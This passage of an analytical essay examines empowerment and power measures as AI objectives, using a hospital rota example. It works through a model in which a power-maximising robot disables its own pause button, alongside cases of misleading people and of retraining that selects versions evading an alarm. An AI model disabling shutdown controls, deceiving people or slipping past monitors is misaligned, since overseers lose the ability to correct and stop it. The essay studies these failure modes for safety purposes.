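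Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first map by moving the key and the goals. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box. These figures can't be read as a rate for assistants in general, because the researchers designed the maps by hand around a narrow hallway and started the user off trapped in a corner. They say that the harm doesn't occur in every layout. They also prove that the bystander must end up worse off if the losses from such blockages exceed the gains from the rest of the assistant's behaviour. This follows almost directly from adding up the gains and losses, and it leaves open how often real assistants would meet the condition.

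The obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 maps, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference to it in the rest. But the user earned significantly less than with an assistant that served only the user. Yang and colleagues say that whether this is a good trade depends on whose interests the assistant should serve. Choosing either score therefore means taking a position in a dispute about values, although people had not noticed this when they chose the original score.

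### Agents that maximise goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham tested their own measure in 2025 on a simulated grid with one robot and one person. A locked door kept the person from a green square. The robot didn't know that the person wanted to get there, and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. So a robot optimising the measure can help someone without guessing what they want. The test provides little evidence about the present objection, though, because nobody else was there and opening the door had no drawbacks.

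*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives what such a robot would do in several small models, but reports no experiments. In one of them, a person orders A or B and makes a mistake 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the goal by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, the person's score for the goal they want is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once and starts again when the two answers differ, the score is 0.964. Asking twice lowers it to 0.958, so the robot asks once.

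In another model, the robot can enable or disable two buttons that let a person pause or destroy it. Each enabled button gives the person one more bit of power, because they can choose whether to press it. But the person loses the robot's help while it is paused, and loses it permanently if they destroy it. For most settings, the robot enables the pause button and disables the destroy button. It also disables the pause button if the person is too likely to use it, or if the robot's help is worth too much. In the paper's numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot running and 90 without it, and the robot leaves the pause button enabled only if it expects to be paused for less than about one step in eleven.

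The true limit is probably much lower. The proof scores a person with I bits as −I^(−ξη), where ξ is the parameter that protects the least powerful and η the one that discourages ups and downs over time. The objective that the paper derives would give −2^(−ξηI), which punishes losses far more heavily. Take ξη = 1, and let d be the number of bits that the robot's help is worth. Compared with the penalty when both buttons are off, the penalty with the pause button on is ½ while the robot runs and 2^(d−1) while it is on pause. If p is the chance of a pause at each step and γ the robot's discount factor, the robot leaves the button on only if

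(1 − γp) × ½ + γp × 2^(d−1) < 1, which means γp < 1/(2^d − 1).

When γ is close to 1, the limit is about one step in three if help is worth 2 bits, and about one step in 1,000 if it is worth 10 bits.

On either calculation, the system is most likely to disable the pause button when people most want to use it. If nurses stopped trusting the rota system, they would press the button often, and a system that predicted this would have more reason to disable it.

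The paper also lists some less welcome behaviour, without analysing it formally. The robot might give people false beliefs about how others will act if true beliefs would make it harder for them to coordinate. Sharma and colleagues would call that disempowerment, but goal-attainment power would rise. The robot might also gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.

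### Maximising less

Heitzig and Potham address such risks with *soft maximisation*. The robot chooses its action at random, and the probability of each action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the expected long-term human power after that action, in bits, and β is the degree of maximisation. If Q is one bit higher for one action than for another, the robot is twice as likely to choose the first action when β is 1, and 32 times as likely when β is 5, the value in the 2025 experiment. The proof about the pause button assumes full maximisation, where β is infinite.

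*A Fair Objective* gives two reasons not to maximise a measure of power fully. The robot's model of the world may be wrong, and the measures "will almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects" of power. Full maximisation might drive those aspects to an undesirable state.

In the rota example, a nurse with n shifts to choose from has log₂ n bits, so the probability of each way of dividing the hours is proportional to n^β.

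| Degree of maximisation β | Chance that all ten hours go to arranging cover | Average of shifts × days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 12.8 |
| 5 | 45% | 7.7 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 |
| Infinite | 100% | 0 |

A system that maximises the measure more softly, by choosing more randomly, does less damage. But picking one of the eleven possible divisions entirely at random would average 15, while the planners' even split gives 25. Soft maximisation can't get back to 25, because the added randomness gives the system no information about notice. Randomness is fairly harmless in a rota, where every division is tolerable for a week, but much less so in a system that has an administrator's password.

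Using soft maximisation therefore means accepting that the measure is incomplete and limiting the harm this does. To choose β well, a designer needs some idea of how badly the measure goes wrong at high scores, but nobody knows this about an aspect of power they have overlooked. A pluralist can accept that the measure is incomplete, having never claimed otherwise, but then the robot's safety depends on something other than the measure.

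The paper also considers using the measure as a limit. The rota system could be given some other job, such as covering every ward, and allowed to take only actions that don't reduce long-term human power. This would remove the incentive to push the number of shifts up to ten. The system could still cut notice if it needed those hours to cover the wards.

### How much correctness each use needs

A measure used just to describe things only has to be roughly right about situations that actually arise, and nobody is searching for the ones where it goes wrong. The count of shifts was accurate enough while the planners ran the rota, and somebody could have corrected any error in the next month's report.

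An alarm can leave out most of what power consists of, so long as it goes off when what people fear happens. A count of passwords can warn of a system escaping control even though it ignores shifts. But the alarm has to be right about rare and dangerous cases, which the managers may never have seen, and it stays reliable only while the system isn't optimising against it. If the managers retrain the system every time the alarm sounds, the training favours versions that don't set it off. Some of those versions will have gained no extra access, but others may have gained it in a way the alarm misses.

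A measure has to meet the strictest requirements when it is used as an objective, though it doesn't have to be correct everywhere. If it underrates a good arrangement, the nurses miss an improvement, but if it overrates a terrible one, the system will pursue it. The highest-scoring states must not include any bad ones, even ones that nobody has seen yet. Wentworth's worry about crude proxies is much stronger for objectives than for descriptions.

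An objective also leaves less room for disagreement than a description does. The nurses and the managers can publish rival descriptions of the system's power side by side, but the rota system has only ten hours to divide, and whichever measure it maximises determines how everyone's week is arranged.

### What could repair an objective

One remedy is a better definition. Heitzig and Potham's measure would count the bystander whom Yang and colleagues' assistant ignored, and would strongly protect anyone with little power. They also suggest a penalty to discourage the robot from misleading people about one another. Each of these changes addresses an omission that somebody has already noticed. Errors can also come from outside the formula, in the list of goals or the robot's model of how people behave. *A Fair Objective* warns that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, leading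 to a kind of wishful thinking, and calls for independent attempts to break the approach.

Using several measures at once helps if they miss different things. If the rota system had to maximise the lower of two numbers, shifts and days' notice, it would choose 5 of each. But Yang and colleagues' four scores were closely related and all covered only the user, so an assistant that had to satisfy all four would have had no more reason to spare the bystander.

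Leaving the measure open to human revision is the only approach that works without anyone knowing in advance what the measure omits. Holtman (2019) values corrigibility, an AI system's openness to such revision, because complex objectives will probably contain loopholes, but warns that discovering one "might not always be a survivable event". He therefore thinks designers should make the original objective as safe as they can. Soft maximisation and limits also help, since they make it more likely that a mistake is small enough to discover and correct.

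The ability to revise the measure also needs protection that doesn't depend on the measure. Suppose the nurses ask the committee to add notice to the rota system's objective, and the new objective would cut their choice of shifts from 10 to 5. By the old measure, each nurse would lose one bit of power, so a system that maximised that measure would have a reason to resist the change. Heitzig and Potham present corrigibility as emerging from their objective, but their two-button model has no button for changing the objective, and the robot controls both buttons. A hospital would need a switch that the system can't disable.

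That model also contains only one person. In the hospital, the nurses may want to stop the system for a week while the managers want to keep it running, and somebody has to decide who can switch it off.
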